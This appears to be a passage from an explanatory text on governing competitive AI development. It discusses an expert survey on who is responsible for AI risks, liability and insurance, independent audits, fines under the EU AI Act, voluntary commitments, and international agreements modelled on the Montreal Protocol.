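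*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public were the most exposed to harm but much less responsible for preventing it. The same is true of aviation, where passengers depend on engineers and inspectors.

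Aviation has mandatory standards and courts that award damages, but Saeri and colleagues point out that AI has few equivalents. AI developers that slow down still lose business to rivals, so they have "structural reasons not to act" on their responsibility. Governments may not correct this, because competitive pressure also tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules.

The experts were fairly hopeful that the risk from competition could be reduced. They put the chance that an AI race would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 17% if nothing changed, and at 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. For dangerous capabilities, their estimate fell proportionally less, from about 22% to 12%.

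These estimates call for a good deal of caution. The study defined a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 billion, and single hurricanes have done more damage than that. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also didn't specify the practical measures, so each expert could imagine a different set. The survey is better evidence of whom experts hold responsible than of which measures would work.

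### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is the closest thing to a carbon price for AI, because it makes developers pay for damage without anyone having to measure the risk in advance. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping six months of tests, and this raises the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 10%. The expected damage rises by $90 million. If other people bear that cost, the developer skips the tests. If the developer has to pay it, testing is cheaper, and the same is true for its competitors.

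This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer has only $400 million, it can lose no more than that, so the expected cost of skipping the tests is 9% of $400 million, or $36 million, and it skips them. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge the $90 million in higher premiums before anything went wrong. But no insurer could cover a disaster that cost trillions, and nobody could collect after human extinction.

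Victims would also need to show who harmed them, as the cities suing oil companies have discovered. Liability therefore suits a case like the Uber crash better than the slow loss of human control over institutions. Liability also wouldn't help German drivers unless lawmakers first made it illegal for pricing software to keep prices high without an agreement.

Since 1975, American law has required the operators of large nuclear reactors to help pay the damages if any one of them has an accident too costly for its own insurance. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are careful. Under a similar fund for frontier AI developers, companies would help pay for accidents caused by a rival's recklessness, which they are well placed to notice.

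Payments can also go to people who lose from a technology. Resources suggests taxing AI profits and investing the money in a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil revenue. The fund could compensate people who lose their jobs, and people with a share in the gains might be less likely to vote for abrupt bans, though the fund wouldn't make a dangerous model safer.

### Audits and fines

If mistrust drives an AI race, inspection can help without any penalty. In the earlier race with a 20% danger, country A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will too. Suppose A starts at 40%, so it races. Inspectors who would catch a secret programme four times out of five then visit B and find nothing:

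chance that B is holding back = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 77%

A should now hold back. Only A's knowledge of B has changed, not either country's payoffs. Inspection helps much less if B thinks the danger is small, because B will then race openly.

An audit is useful only if the auditor is honest. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to make auditors more honest in an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers that choose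 and pay their own auditors will give them the same incentive to report falsely.

Fines have to be large enough to deter companies. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That would hardly deter a company that could gain $50 million by breaking its plan. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so a one-in-ten chance of the full fine amounts to an expected loss of $60 million, more than the $50 million gain. The Commission can also demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly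 the Commission will use them.

The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, much as the border charge applies to foreign steel. Its main weakness is that it has less control over models that developers use only for their own research, where a race may be most dangerous.

### Agreeing on a pace

Companies and governments have often relied on voluntary promises. In July 2023, for example, leading AI companies made safety commitments to the White House. Such promises don't change the incentives. They can still help when all the companies would prefer to slow down but need reassurance that the others will too, but they won't stop a company that expects to gain by breaking them.

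Conditional promises have the same limitation, and the European Union has made several on climate. In 1992 the European Community, its predecessor, proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one too. They refused, and the Community dropped the proposal. Before Kyoto the EU offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did, and ended up promising 8%. Anthropic's policy of matching its competitors' restraint can fail in the same way if they don't want to hold back.

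Amodei's call for legislation to set a common pace is more promising, because a law can bind companies that would rather not slow down. Within one country, such a law would work like a rule that applies to every steelmaker. Resources reports that the White House may review new models before companies release them, but argues that a law passed by Congress could be more transparent and consistent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle to such rules within a country is usually that regulators lack money and expertise.

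A national law still leaves foreign developers free to continue. The table compares the conditions for an international agreement on advanced AI with those for ozone and fossil fuels.

| | CFCs | Fossil fuels | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | A few chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A few developers |
| Substitute | Sold by the same companies | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel and flying | None with the same abilities |
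| Is it worth acting alone? | Yes, for the United States | Only for the cheapest cuts | Depends on the danger |
| What members can withhold | CFCs and products containing them | General trade, at a cost to themselves | Advanced chips |

Advanced AI resembles CFCs in two helpful ways. Few companies would have to change, and only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, so countries that agreed on a pace of development could refuse to sell chips to countries that hadn't. But a developer that gives up its most capable model is more like an oil company, because it has nothing comparable to sell instead. Governments could reduce that loss by funding narrower systems, such as ones that only design drugs, though these wouldn't satisfy a state that wants military power.

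Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a sign that even hostile states can agree to limit a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, during the Cold War, and each could watch the other's missile sites by satellite. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew 30 years later, and 30 years would be a very long time in AI.

### Do rules come too early, or protect the biggest companies?

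Strict rules can help the companies they are meant to restrain. If complying costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. So large developers may welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Resources says that AI companies have pushed for federal intervention for years and need it to deliver the returns their investors demand.

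Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act fall mainly on companies that train models with enormous computing power, which few start-ups can afford. A start-up that succeeds will eventually reach the threshold, but by then it will have more money to comply.

A rule that benefits large companies isn't always a bad one, either. Barrett notes that the makers of CFCs were the companies best placed to produce the replacements, and that the Montreal Protocol opened new markets for the replacements as it closed the old ones. This probably made the treaty easier to agree. Such a rule is justified if it reduces the harm by enough to outweigh the lost competition. The loss of competition is a stronger objection to AI rules than it was to the Montreal Protocol, because nobody can yet measure how much harm an AI rule prevents.

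Others object that governments don't know enough to regulate AI well. A rule based on computing power, for example, may miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less. Governments also faced uncertainty over ozone, but they signed the Montreal Protocol shortly before scientists had firm evidence that CFCs were causing the hole over the Antarctic.

They managed this by starting with a partial measure, a 50% cut, and revising it as they learned more. By 1998 they had changed the treaty seven times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts this procedure for gradually tightening the controls among the treaty's main innovations. AI rules could start the same way, with audits and incident reports, which would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. This approach requires enough time to revise the rules before the worst harm occurs. There was enough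 time for ozone, but if AI develops as fast as some of its builders expect, there may be no time to strengthen rules that start out too weak.
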